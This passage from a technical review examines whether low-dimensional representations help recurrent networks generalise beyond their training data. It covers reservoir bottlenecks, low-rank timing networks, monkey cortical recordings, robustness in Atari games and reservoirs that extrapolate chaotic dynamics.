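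The systems also run at different speeds. Rajpal and Goodman measure speed by the decay time of the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and a delayed copy of itself. The decay time is the delay at which the autocorrelation falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. It is 0.19 time units for the Lorenz system and 1.19 for Sprott B. If both were sampled at the same interval, the Lorenz series would change much more between samples and be harder to forecast. Rajpal and Goodman therefore simulate every system in steps of 0.001 and keep only N_τ equally spaced samples per decay time. A smaller N_τ leaves longer gaps between samples, which makes the task harder.

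A forecaster could simply extend the Lissajous curve in a straight line from the last two samples, predicting 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Without noise, its largest error on the curve's fastest component, sin(5t), is 0.8 per cent of the amplitude at N_τ = 20 and 12 per cent at N_τ = 5. This rule treats each input separately and contains nothing specific to any system or rotation. So when samples are closely spaced, as at N_τ = 20, a good next-step forecast for a new system doesn't prove that the network has inferred that system's dynamics.

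The table gives each system's decay time and the gap between samples at N_τ = 20. The last column shows how much a small distance between two trajectories grows, on average, from one sample to the next. It follows from the decay times and the Lyapunov exponents (rates of separation) that Rajpal and Goodman list.

| System | Use | Decay time | Gap between samples | Growth per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
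| Lorenz | Training | 0.190 | 0.0095 | 0.9% |
| Rössler | Training | 0.921 | 0.046 | 0.3% |
| Sprott B | Training | 1.188 | 0.059 | 1.0% |
| Chen | Test | 0.096 | 0.0048 | 1.0% |
| Sprott A | Test | 1.163 | 0.058 | 0.1% |
| Lissajous | Test | 0.348 | 0.017 | 0% |

Subsampling gives the six systems the same speed, but they still differ in how chaotic they are. Chen is about as chaotic per sample as Sprott B, while Sprott A and the Lissajous curve are the least chaotic.

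The held-out systems also differ in how closely they resemble the training systems. The Chen equations contain the same terms as the Lorenz equations, with different coefficients. For example, x₂ changes at the rate 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ in the Lorenz system and −7x₁ + 28x₂ − x₁x₃ in the Chen system. Sprott A and the Lissajous curve differ in form from all the training systems.

### The network and one training step

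The linear bottleneck layer V sits between the 500-unit reservoir and the readout C, which predicts the next ten inputs. An automatic search chose the reservoir's general settings, such as its leak rate and input scale, to minimise the error on unseen rotations of the three training systems. The network did not train on those rotations, but they influenced its design. The search did not use the held-out systems.

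With a bottleneck of ten units, one training step works as follows:

1. The reservoir processes twelve sequences of 10,000 samples. Each comes from one of the training systems, with its own random rotation and starting point. Rajpal and Goodman discard the first 1,000 states of each, which still depend on the reservoir's arbitrary starting state. This leaves about 108,000 states of 500 numbers.
2. The bottleneck layer reduces each state to ten numbers. This takes 5,000 weights, as many as a direct readout from the reservoir would have.
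3. Ridge regression fits a single readout C to all twelve sequences at once. The formula is the same as for a plain reservoir, with the bottleneck states in place of the reservoir states. This readout has only 100 weights.
4. The training program compares the predictions with the true next inputs and computes the mean squared error.
5. Backpropagation calculates how each weight in V affects this error, and the optimiser adjusts V slightly to reduce it. C needs no such adjustment, because the next step computes it afresh.

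Step 5 is complicated because V affects the error both through the bottleneck states and through the readout computed from them. The formula for C consists of matrix multiplications and one inversion, which are all differentiable, so the error signal can pass through the regression. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) used the same technique to train image classifiers that learn a new task from a few examples.

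Because the readout is always the best one for the current bottleneck, some changes to V don't affect the predictions when the ridge penalty α is small. If every weight in V doubles, the regression halves C and the predictions stay the same. Multiplying V by any invertible 10 × 10 matrix also leaves them unchanged. Training therefore amounts to choosing a ten-dimensional subspace of the reservoir's 500-dimensional state for the readout to use.

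Rajpal and Goodman repeat this for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and describe the result as essentially meta-learning (learning how to learn). But the comparison with Bertinetto and colleagues is loose. In their method, every new task gets its own readout, fitted to a few labelled examples of that task. In the reservoir experiment, no weights change when a new rotation or system arrives, including those of the readout, so only the reservoir's state, which depends on the recent inputs, can reflect the new conditions.

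### Results with and without the bottleneck

At N_τ = 20, the network with a bottleneck predicted both unseen rotations of the training systems and the held-out systems. Without the bottleneck, it fitted the training data but failed on both tests. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the network overfits without the bottleneck, although they don't explain in their methods section how they trained that version.

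The failure on new rotations is the more surprising result, because a rotated Lorenz trajectory obeys the same equations as the original and differs only in its orientation among the ten inputs. A network that fails on new rotations has learned something that applies only to the orientations in its training set.

Harder tasks raised the error everywhere. As N_τ fell, the error grew on the training data, the unseen rotations and the held-out systems.

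Rajpal and Goodman also varied the width of the bottleneck. The error on both tests was lowest at ten units, the same as the number of inputs, even though the systems have only three underlying variables. It fell steadily as the layer widened to ten units and rose slightly beyond that. Principal component analysis showed that the layer's activity was still low-dimensional and matched the dimension of the underlying system. Rajpal and Goodman therefore call the representation overcomplete, meaning that it has more units than its activity needs. They argue that the spare units help the network find a general solution in a common latent space, where the latent state consists of the system's three underlying variables.

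A simpler explanation for why narrow layers do badly is geometric. A linear readout from three units can only produce predictions within one fixed three-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional input space, shifted by a constant. Each rotation puts the trajectory in a different slice, so a three-unit layer can't predict them all well. A ten-unit layer is as wide as the output, so it doesn't restrict which linear predictions are possible. Over many rotations, accurate predictions fill all ten dimensions, so the bottleneck states that produce them must too. The activity can therefore be three-dimensional only within a single sequence.

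### Does the representation match the true state?

To find out what the bottleneck had learned, Rajpal and Goodman compared the three strongest principal components of its activity with the true latent state x. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two are uncorrelated (*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, 2020). The similarity grew with the width of the bottleneck and peaked at ten units, for both unseen rotations and held-out systems. Rajpal and Goodman take this as confirmation that the layer learns the true latent states.

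Invertible linear transformations don't change the score, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) notes, so a rotated or stretched copy of the true state scores as well as an exact one. Without noise, the raw input would score a perfect 1 on any single sequence, because y = Rx is a linear transformation of x. A high score on each sequence therefore shows only that the representation has kept the latent state. The map needed to recover that state could still differ from one rotation to the next.

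Rajpal and Goodman describe the representation as rotation-invariant, but a strictly invariant layer could not do the task, as in the circle example. Three components of the activity might be invariant, though the layer as a whole must also encode the orientation.

### How the two test errors relate

Rajpal and Goodman call the error on unseen rotations the validation loss and the error on held-out systems the generalisation loss. Across all their trained networks and difficulty levels, the correlation between the two was 0.336, so either one accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance in the other. Most of this correlation came from difficulty, since a small N_τ raises both losses. When they controlled for difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.028. At individual difficulty levels, it was weakly positive for the harder tasks and weakly negative for the easier ones.

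At the same time, the ratio of generalisation loss to validation loss was consistently close to 1, with a median slightly below 1. The two findings are compatible because if every network had an error of about 0.01 on both tests, with small random differences, the ratio would be close to 1 and the correlation close to zero.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the network's performance depends on how difficult the task is and how chaotic the system is, not on whether the system was in the training set. The ratio is good evidence that the network didn't just memorise the Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B equations. But the ratio also depends on how hard the held-out systems are to predict. Two of the three are the least chaotic in the experiment, which may have helped to keep the ratio low. A stricter test would compare the network's error on each held-out system with that of a network trained on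 the same system.

### What Rajpal and Goodman conclude, and what they leave open

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that learning a low-dimensional representation gives a network a functional advantage, which could explain why brains have neural manifolds. They connect this advantage to causal emergence (roughly, the representation predicts its own future better than the reservoir's individual units do). They also report similar changes in emergence in recordings from rats learning a maze.

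In the abstract, they call the bottleneck "necessary for rotational and out-of-distribution generalisation". They are more cautious in the discussion, where they say it is unclear whether an emergent representation is a necessary condition. They leave open whether a network can generalise in this way without a compressed and emergent representation, which they suggest as future work. The claim in the abstract is about a layer in the network, while the open question is about the representation that the layer learns.

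Even the claim about the layer goes further than the comparison allows. One reservoir of 500 units failed without a bottleneck, but a larger reservoir, a stronger ridge penalty or more varied training data might have worked without one. Rajpal and Goodman also say they don't address two known objections to the link between compression and generalisation: Saxe and colleagues' finding that networks can generalise without compressing, and the exponential number of examples in Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues' bound.

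The paper's current version, its second, still has "necessary" in the abstract. In a November follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) kept the bottleneck at ten units and varied the reservoir, using five random reservoirs and 100 combinations of settings. The error on unseen rotations and held-out systems again fell during training, so the July result probably doesn't depend on one lucky reservoir. But they included no network without a bottleneck, so the follow-up doesn't test again whether one is necessary.

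The July network also can't run in closed loop, so it can't simulate a held-out system on its own. Jalan and colleagues describe closed-loop running as the usual test of ordinary reservoirs after training.

Even a perfect model couldn't track a chaotic system for long. At N_τ = 20, a small error in the state of the Lorenz system grows tenfold in about 270 samples. The realistic goal is a simulation with the right shape and long-run statistics, which a low next-step error doesn't guarantee.

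Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, examined the problem with a much simpler recurrent model. It receives a 2,000-sample recording of a new system. At each step, the model finds the recorded point closest to its current state and calculates the offset between them. Its next state is the point that came next in the recording, plus *a* times that offset. If *a* is below 1, deviations from the recording shrink and the model can't produce chaos. If *a* is slightly above 1, nearby trajectories separate and the model can become chaotic.

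Hemmer and colleagues fitted this model to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. When they minimised the next-step error, a was mostly below 1, so the model lost the chaos. When they instead matched the long-run distribution of states, the median a was about 1.01, and the model's Lyapunov exponents correlated with the true ones at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 after next-step fitting. Rajpal and Goodman also trained their bottleneck on next-step error alone, which may partly explain why their network fails in closed loop.

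## Low-rank recurrent networks that extrapolate when given a control input

Rajpal and Goodman narrowed the path out of their reservoir without changing its recurrent weights, whereas Beiran and colleagues constrained the recurrent weights themselves. Beiran and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 units to produce time intervals, and compared low-rank networks with unconstrained ones, in which training could change every recurrent weight independently. Low rank helped the networks extrapolate, but only if they also received a control input.

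### How low rank confines the activity

These networks run in continuous time. Their state x lists the total input to each unit before the tanh function squashes it. Without noise, it changes according to

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + I₁u₁ + I₂u₂ + …,

where τ is 100 milliseconds, each u is an input signal, and each I is a vector of N weights that distributes that signal across the units. In a network of rank R, the recurrent weights are

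W = (1/N) Σᵣ mᵣnᵣᵀ,

where r runs from 1 to R. Training adjusts the vectors m and n directly, so a rank-two network has 4,000 recurrent numbers to learn, against a million in an unconstrained network.

The limit of R + Nᵢₙ dimensions follows in four steps:

1. Each product nᵣᵀ tanh(x) is a single number, so the recurrent term W tanh(x) is always a weighted sum of the R vectors m.
2. The input term is always a weighted sum of the Nᵢₙ vectors I.
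3. The term −x pulls the state straight towards zero, which adds no new direction.
4. A state that starts within the space spanned by these R + Nᵢₙ vectors therefore never leaves it. If the state starts outside, only −x acts on the part that sticks out. That part shrinks to about 5 per cent of its size within 300 milliseconds.

The state can then be written as x = Σᵣ κᵣmᵣ + Σₛ vₛIₛ, where each κ and each v is one number that changes over time. If the input vectors are perpendicular to the vectors m, the equation for x splits into

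τ dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + (1/N) nᵣᵀ tanh(Σ κm + Σ vI)

τ dvₛ/dt = −vₛ + uₛ

For a rank-two network with one control input, the thousand equations reduce to three. Because the control input is constant, its variable v soon settles at the value of u, and the state then moves in a plane with coordinates κ₁ and κ₂. The control input still appears inside the tanh, so each value of it produces a different pattern of flow in the plane without any change to the network's weights.

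The limit applies to x, not to the units' outputs, tanh(x). The tanh bends the flat space into a curved one, which can have a higher embedding dimension, although its intrinsic dimension is still at most R + Nᵢₙ. The derivation also describes only the noise-free part of the activity. Beiran and colleagues gave each unit its own noise during training, and Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues calculated that this kind of noise spreads activity over all N dimensions.

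### Three timing tasks

In every task, a brief pulse called Set marks the start of the interval. The output must then rise linearly from −0.5 to 0.5, and the time this takes is the interval the network produces. Beiran and colleagues trained networks of rank one, two and so on, and kept the lowest rank whose error matched that of a full-rank network. The table summarises the results for inputs beyond the training range.

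| Task | What indicates the interval | Lowest sufficient rank | Low-rank networks | Unconstrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-Set-Go | Strength of a constant cue | 2 | Longer intervals for stronger cues | No ramp |
| Measure-Wait-Go | Time between two pulses | 3 | Output stays near the longest trained interval | The same |
| Measure-Wait-Go with context | Time between two pulses, plus a constant signal for the range | 3 | New context signals shift the range of intervals | Little effect |

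The Cue-Set-Go task had four training intervals, from 800 to 1,550 milliseconds, with cue strengths from 0 to 0.25. The rank-two and unconstrained networks fitted these equally well, and both handled cue strengths in between. With cues stronger than 0.25, the rank-two networks produced even longer intervals, while the unconstrained networks stopped producing a ramp.

Beiran and colleagues counted a network as extrapolating if its intervals kept rising smoothly with the cue. This is easier than producing the correct interval. The target intervals rose in proportion to the cue, so a cue of 0.35 should give 1,850 milliseconds.

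In Measure-Wait-Go, the network has to time the gap between two pulses, remember it for 200 to 1,500 milliseconds, and reproduce it after the Set cue. The range of intervals was the same as before. Neither kind of network could produce intervals much longer than those it had trained on, so low rank alone was not enough for extrapolation.

Beiran and colleagues then added a context signal to the same task. The signal was 0 when the interval came from the range 800–1,550 milliseconds, and 0.1 when it came from 1,600–3,100 milliseconds. It was redundant, because the pulses already gave the interval. But raising it above 0.1 made the rank-three networks produce intervals longer than any in training, and values below 0 had the opposite effect. The highest useful value varied from one trained network to the next. The unconstrained networks had also learned both ranges, but they made little use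 of the context signal, so new values hardly changed their output.

Even the low-rank networks did not extrapolate when given only a longer interval between the pulses. In any one context, the output levelled off near the longest interval in that context's range. The networks extrapolated only when something outside them set the context signal to a suitable new value. Beiran and colleagues propose a simple way to set it, as a linear function of a running average of recent intervals. If the signal is 0 for an average of 1,150 milliseconds and 0.1 for 2,350, it would be 0.2 for 3,550.

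This arrangement suits shifts along a single known quantity, such as the length of an interval. Rajpal and Goodman instead tested new random rotations, which are not larger or smaller values of anything in the training set, and their network received no signal indicating which rotation applied.

A network that has to infer the context may fail even on a simple shift. In *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*, conventional RNNs had to infer the underlying mean of noisy observations. They did well when the mean was close to its training values, but steadily worse as it moved below 0.2 or above 0.8.

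The low-rank and unconstrained networks differed in more than rank. The low-rank networks had far fewer weights to learn, and they began training with weights that already produced slow collective activity, whereas the unconstrained networks began with independent random weights. Beiran and colleagues compared only the lowest sufficient rank with no constraint. They leave open how low the dimension has to be, and say that other kinds of regularisation might work as well or better. Low rank can also arise without a direct constraint. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, networks whose units divide their input by the pooled activity of other units ended up with a much lower effective rank than standard recurrent networks.

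### How a constant signal changes the speed

The activity of a rank-two network fits in a plane, so Beiran and colleagues could plot how the state moves from every starting point. In Cue-Set-Go, the state quickly falls onto a ring and then drifts slowly along it. The ring contains two stable resting points and two saddle points, where the state can balance until a small push carries it away. The state begins each trial at one resting point. The Set pulse pushes it past a saddle, and it then travels slowly round the ring to the other resting point. Its position on the ring therefore indicates the time since Set, and the readout converts that position into the ramp.

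A stronger cue shifts the ring in the direction of the cue's input weights and slows the movement along it. The rings for different cues are parallel, like slices of a cylinder. Cues beyond the training range extend the cylinder, so the shape of the path stays the same and only the travel time changes. Beiran and colleagues don't give a comparable picture for the unconstrained networks, because a few variables can't fully describe their activity. A likely reason these networks fail to extrapolate is that a strong unfamiliar cue can push their state in many directions that training never shaped.

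Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, explain why a constant input can't change how quickly a linear system approaches its final state. In the one-variable system τ dx/dt = −x + u, the state approaches u with a time constant of τ, whatever u is. Doubling the input doubles the final value but leaves the time constant the same. Changing the time constant requires changing the connections. In a network with tanh units, a constant input can change the time constant indirectly, because it pushes units towards the flatter parts of the tanh curve, where they respond less to each other.

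This effect has to be small, however, or it destroys the ring. Beiran and colleagues showed that in very large networks with random Gaussian weights, the ring exists where the average slope of the tanh function, multiplied by the strength of the recurrent loop, equals 1. With suitable scaling, the average slope depends only on κ₁² + κ₂² + v², so this sum has to stay constant. If the ring has a radius of 1 without a cue, a cue with v = 0.6 shrinks it to 0.8, and v = 1 makes it vanish.

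That calculation applies to an input whose weights are unrelated to the recurrent weights. If the input weights overlap with the vectors n, the input also pushes the state directly within the plane of the ring, so a weak input can change the speed substantially while the ring keeps almost the same shape. Beiran and colleagues checked this in the trained networks by deleting parts of the input weights. The networks failed the tasks without the part that overlaps with the recurrent weights, but performed nearly as well as before when only that part remained. The researchers also built networks by hand on this principle, without training, and these performed the timing tasks over a large range of inputs.

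The same analysis explains why the networks fail to extrapolate on Measure-Wait-Go without a context signal. In the rank-three networks, the state moves on a sphere, and its position along a short line on that sphere stores the measured interval. An interval longer than any in training moves the state to the end of the line, which represents the longest interval the network learned. A context signal leaves the sphere largely unchanged but alters how fast the state moves on it, so the same positions lead to longer or shorter outputs.

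The useful property of these networks is that their state follows a path whose shape doesn't depend on the control input. Low rank made such a path easier to find but doesn't guarantee one. For example, Beiran and colleagues show a rank-two network with two resting points and no ring, whose state approaches those points along many different curves.

### Recordings from monkeys

Beiran and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in two macaques. Each monkey saw two flashes and then had to move its eyes after an interval equal to the gap between them. The gap came from a fast range (480–800 milliseconds) or a slow one (800–1,200 milliseconds), and the colour of a spot on the screen indicated which. During the task, they recorded from the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area involved in timing, with 619 neurons in one monkey and 542 in the other.

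The activity matched that of the low-rank networks. It followed roughly parallel paths in the two contexts, separated along one direction, and removing that direction from the data made the paths largely overlap. The activity moved along its path faster in the fast context, but only from about 200 milliseconds after the first flash.

An earlier experiment, which Stine and Jazayeri review, suggests that the control signal might come from the thalamus. Monkeys performed a version of Cue-Set-Go with intervals of 800 and 1,500 milliseconds. Neurons in the same cortical area went through the same pattern of activity at different speeds for the two intervals. The thalamic neurons that project to this area mostly kept a steady level of activity, which depended on the cue.

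In a new experiment, Beiran and colleagues changed the range of intervals partway through a session without changing the colour of the spot. After the switch, the monkeys' neural activity moved to an intermediate position along the context direction and evolved at an intermediate speed. The low-rank network did the same when it updated its context signal from recent intervals. But the new condition was a single interval of 720 milliseconds, which both monkeys already knew from both contexts. The recordings therefore support speed control and adaptation, but Beiran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data to test their prediction of generalisation to unfamiliar conditions.

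### Low rank in game-playing networks

Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, tested low-rank networks without a control input, on a different kind of distribution shift. They trained an expert agent for each of two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and recorded 100 games played by each expert. Recurrent networks with 64 units learned to copy the expert's moves, then had to play on their own, so each move affected what they saw next. A third task used the HalfCheetah running robot.

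Tumma and colleagues created the distribution shift by damaging the images while keeping the rules of the game the same. They cut out the centre, brightened or darkened the picture, blurred it or added noise, each with a probability of 10 per cent per frame. The networks included plain RNNs, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use gates to control what they store, and closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), in which a gate mixes the outputs of two plain RNNs.

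The table gives their average rewards for rank five and full rank, with no weights deleted. Tumma and colleagues divided each reward by the expert's reward under the same conditions, so a score above 1 means the network got a higher reward than the expert.

| Game and network | Normal images, rank 5 | Normal images, full rank | Damaged images, rank 5 | Damaged images, full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
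| Seaquest, CfC | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Seaquest, LSTM | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Seaquest, plain RNN | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Alien, CfC | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Alien, LSTM | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Alien, plain RNN | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Tumma and colleagues conclude that high-rank networks did best on normal images and that low-rank CfCs did best on damaged ones. The Alien results fit this conclusion well. On Seaquest, most networks also did better on damaged images at rank five, but the best score, 1.28, came from the full-rank CfC. Scores also vary unevenly between neighbouring ranks. For example, Seaquest CfCs scored 1.12, 1.12, 0.76, 0.95 and 1.28 on damaged images from rank one to full rank. On the HalfCheetah task, rank made little difference under shift, and networks with no deleted weights all scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Low rank seems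 to help on average, but the effect depends on the game and the type of network.

Tumma and colleagues attribute the benefit to how low-rank matrices shrink disturbances in the hidden state. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a vector along each of its independent directions. At the start of training, the full-rank matrix has 64 singular values of 1, so it passes on a disturbance at full size. The rank-five matrix has five singular values of 1 and 59 of 0, so it removes the parts of a disturbance that lie in those 59 directions. A random disturbance of size 1 therefore shrinks to about √(5/64), or 0.28, in one step. After training, the singular values still fell off faster at lower rank.

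The second part of the explanation is memory span, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of W. For the rank-five matrix, this eigenvalue is also about 0.28 at the start of training. Ignoring the tanh function and the gates, about 2 per cent of an input's influence remains after three further steps. According to Tumma and colleagues, this short memory helps in these games, because the right move usually depends on the last few frames, and a network with a longer memory can learn misleading connections to much earlier ones. A network with such a short memory would fail at Measure-Wait-Go.

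Deleting weights at random also shortened the networks' memory, but it didn't make them more robust to damaged images. Tumma and colleagues attribute this to the singular values becoming more even as more weights were deleted, which let disturbances persist in many directions. If they are right, low rank helps because it damps errors. That has little to do with the information bottleneck, since a single hidden variable can respond weakly to disturbances and still record the input in great detail.

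*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) also examines how strongly a recurrent network amplifies a change in its input. It uses spectral analysis to estimate the most that a shift can increase the error. A training method based on this estimate reduced the error on out-of-distribution data.

### Steadier replay on a fixed manifold

Low-dimensional activity can also protect a network from its own errors. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, compared an ordinary random network with one whose activity stays within a fixed flat subspace, or manifold. They built the second network's weights as

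W = QWₖQᵀ,

where Q has k = 3 perpendicular columns of length 1, drawn at random, and Wₖ is a random 3 × 3 matrix. Any activity outside the three directions dies away, for the same reason as in step 4 above. Only the readout learns, through a rule that tracks the main directions of the activity and fits the output to them.

The networks learned a sine wave with two cycles per second. Godin and Thivierge then froze the readout and ran the networks in closed loop. Both networks did about equally well for the first six cycles, but the unconstrained network's error grew faster and was clearly larger by cycles 50 to 55. Replaying handwritten digits as pen movements gave a similar result. When the researchers added noise to the signal the networks were learning, the constrained network again had the smaller error, and the error rose with k.

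In these tests, the network always had to reproduce the signal it was trained on. The constrained network was more robust to noise and accumulated error, but it wasn't tested on a new distribution. Its lower dimension may not be the only cause of this robustness. With the default settings, the largest eigenvalue of W is around 0.3 in the constrained network and 1.5 in the unconstrained one. A random network of this kind tends to become chaotic when that eigenvalue is above 1, so the constrained network may be steadier simply because its recurrent connections are weaker. Godin and Thivierge repeated the learning experiment with the variance of the activity matched within the manifold, and the constrained network kept its advantage, but matching the variance doesn't remove the difference in eigenvalues.

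The constraint also caused FORCE, a common method for training the readout, to fail, even when the manifold had only one dimension fewer than the full space. FORCE fits weights in all N directions and becomes unstable when some of those directions contain no activity.

### Other recent tests of low rank

Neuroscientists now use low-rank networks to explain many abilities. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) lists selection by context, flexible timing and the use of one network for several outputs. There is less evidence that low rank helps in new conditions, and some recent work suggests the opposite. For example, trained full-rank networks lost accuracy at unfamiliar speeds when Hawes and Nolan reduced their rank.

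A low-rank network can also match a high-rank one on its task while using a simpler strategy. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, low-rank networks chased a moving target about as successfully as high-rank ones, but only the high-rank networks learned to anticipate where it was going. This result doesn't test extrapolation, but anticipating the target could matter when it moves in a new way.

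Solutions other than slow movement along a fixed path can also extrapolate. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds them by training one network on a task, training another with a penalty that grows when the first network's activity linearly predicts its own, and then repeating the process. The resulting networks kept information in continually changing patterns of activity, without resting points or slow manifolds, and sometimes did better than the usual solutions in difficult out-of-distribution conditions. Kim and colleagues' reservoir extrapolates along a control input without a low-rank limit on its recurrent weights, so low rank isn't always necessary for this kind of extrapolation.

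## Recurrent networks that generalise without a bottleneck

Several recurrent networks generalise out of distribution without a bottleneck, so a bottleneck is not necessary in general. The clearest cases are reservoirs with a direct readout, which uses the activity of every unit and has no narrow layer in front of it. None of these reservoirs was tested on Rajpal and Goodman's task, which was to forecast under a new rotation without any signal to identify it, so a bottleneck could still be necessary for that task.

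### Shifting and stretching a chaotic system

Kim and colleagues trained a 300-unit reservoir whose readout computes the three Lorenz coordinates from all 300 units, using 900 weights fitted by least squares without a ridge penalty. The training data were four copies of a Lorenz trajectory, shifted by 0, 1, 2 and 3 units along the x₁ axis, with the size of the shift as the control input. They then closed the loop and moved the control input slowly from −40 to 40 in a single run. The output kept the Lorenz system's butterfly shape and moved along the axis with the control input. The butterfly is about 40 units wide in that direction, so at the extremes it had moved by roughly its full width.

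The same method worked for changes of shape. Kim and colleagues multiplied x₁ by 1 − 0.012c, where c is the control input, and the narrowest training copy was only 3.6 per cent narrower than the original. After training, the output narrowed and widened smoothly as c ran from −40 to 40, and the formula gives a change of 48 per cent at each end of that range. Shifts and stretches along other axes also worked, as did shears, which slant the shape. One reservoir with two control inputs learned to shift the butterfly along two axes independently. Kim and colleagues judged these results mainly by the shape of the plotted trajectories, which shows that the reservoir extrapolates but not how accurately.

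### How the control input works

To analyse the reservoir, Kim and colleagues replaced the tanh function with its quadratic approximation around a fixed operating point. Suppose a unit receives feedback f from the rest of the network and has a control weight g. Its response is then

u(f + gc) + v(f + gc)² = uf + vf² + ugc + 2vgc·f + vg²c²,

where u is the slope of the tanh curve at the operating point and v is half its curvature. The terms uf and vf² are the unit's response without a control input. The term ugc is a constant push, which shifts the network's state. The term 2vgc·f changes the slope of the unit's response to the rest of the network from u to u + 2vgc, which stretches the dynamics.

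For a unit whose output at the operating point is 0.9, u is 0.19 and v is −0.171. With the largest control weight in the experiment, 0.002, the unit's slope changes by about 1 per cent at c = 3 and about 14 per cent at c = 40. At c = 40 the last term, vg²c², is a fourteenth of the constant push, so the effect of the control input stays close to linear over the whole range.

Training the readout turns these small effects into the desired transformation:

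1. The readout fits all four copies at once, so its output has to grow by one unit whenever c does. Because the copies are close together, the fit also captures how the output should respond to a very small change in c.
2. In closed loop, a small increase in c changes the state directly through the control weights. It also changes the state indirectly, because the shifted output becomes the next input.
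3. The readout converts the changed state into an output with the matching shift, so the loop settles into a consistent trajectory at the new value of c.
4. The same relation holds at the new value, so further small increases carry the output beyond the training range.

Kim and colleagues derived a formula for how the state should change when c changes. For a jump of 20, the predicted state gave the expected shifted butterfly.

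Kim and colleagues simulated the quadratic network itself, so the experiment doesn't establish that tanh units, which saturate, would extrapolate as far. The Lorenz equations contain only linear and quadratic terms, so a network of the same mathematical form may learn them more easily. They also could not guarantee success for a given reservoir or say in advance how far apart the training examples should be.

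### Predicting chaos from calm data

A harder test involved a bifurcation, which is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour. The Lorenz equations have a parameter ρ and a resting point at the centre of each wing of the butterfly. Below about ρ = 24.7, both resting points are stable, so a trajectory that starts near one spirals into it. Above that value, they are unstable, and the trajectory wanders chaotically between the wings.

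Kim and colleagues trained a reservoir on four calm trajectories, two with ρ = 23 and a control input of 0, and two with ρ = 24 and a control input of 1. When they raised the control input to 5, which would correspond to ρ = 28, the output left its resting point and traced the butterfly. In a second version, the training trajectories had ρ = 21, 22, 23 and 24. All of them approached the same resting point, so the data contained only one wing, but the output still developed both.

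The network's eigenvalues near its resting point are part of the explanation. A small disturbance dies out if their real parts are all negative and grows if any is positive. In the trained network, the real part of the leading pair rose smoothly with the control input and crossed zero, as it does in the Lorenz system. The reservoir thus continued a trend already present in the calm data. But eigenvalues at one resting point describe only what happens close to it, so they can't explain how the output acquired the correct second wing. Kim and colleagues leave that question to future work.

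### Forecasting from regions absent from training

The reservoirs of Norton and colleagues had no control input, and their training and test data came from the same system but with different starting points. Some systems have several attractors, which are states or sets of states that trajectories approach and then don't leave. The starting points that lead to a given attractor make up its basin of attraction. Basins don't overlap, so training data from one basin include no state from any other.

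The simpler of their two systems is the Duffing oscillator, with position x and velocity y:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − x³/10 − y/2

The system has stable resting points at x ≈ −3.16 and x ≈ 3.16. Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir of 75 units on ten trajectories, all from the left basin, each 500 samples long. They then fed it the first ten observations of each new trajectory and ran it in closed loop up to step 2,000. With both position and velocity as inputs, it predicted the correct resting point for 35 of 36 test trajectories, including those in the right basin. With position alone, its errors over a grid of 22,500 starting points were concentrated near the boundary between the basins, where a tiny error can change which resting point the forecast reaches.

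The result depended on how widely the training trajectories ranged. Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities between −10 and 10. With limits of ±8 or ±6, the reservoir still found the unseen resting point but made more errors for distant starts. With limits of ±4, it missed the right resting point, and trajectories settled at a false one near x = 1.11. Adding more training trajectories from a narrow range didn't help much. Once the range reached about ±7, a reservoir trained on the left basin alone was as reliable as one trained on both.

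A likely reason is that trajectories in the left basin pass through positions on the right. For example, a trajectory that starts at x = 2 with velocity −4 crosses the middle and comes to rest on the left. Its combinations of position and velocity never occur in the right basin, but they still carry information about the forces on that side. The extrapolation is therefore real, but shorter than the phrase "unseen basin" suggests.

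The second system was a pendulum with an iron bob above three magnets, any of which can capture it. The boundaries between its basins resemble a fractal, so Norton and colleagues used 2,500 units, 100 training trajectories from one basin and 100 observations to start each forecast. The reservoir predicted the correct magnet in 67 per cent of 90,000 forecasts. Always choosing the magnet nearest to the last observation was correct in 47 per cent. With only 25 observations, the reservoir's accuracy dropped to 54 per cent.

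Only nine of the 90,000 forecasts ended at an attractor that doesn't exist. But near one of the two unseen magnets, the reservoir also made a systematic error, predicting that the bob would circle for ever in a small loop instead of coming to rest. The overall map of basins was still close to the true one, and in many settings a reservoir trained on all three basins did no better.

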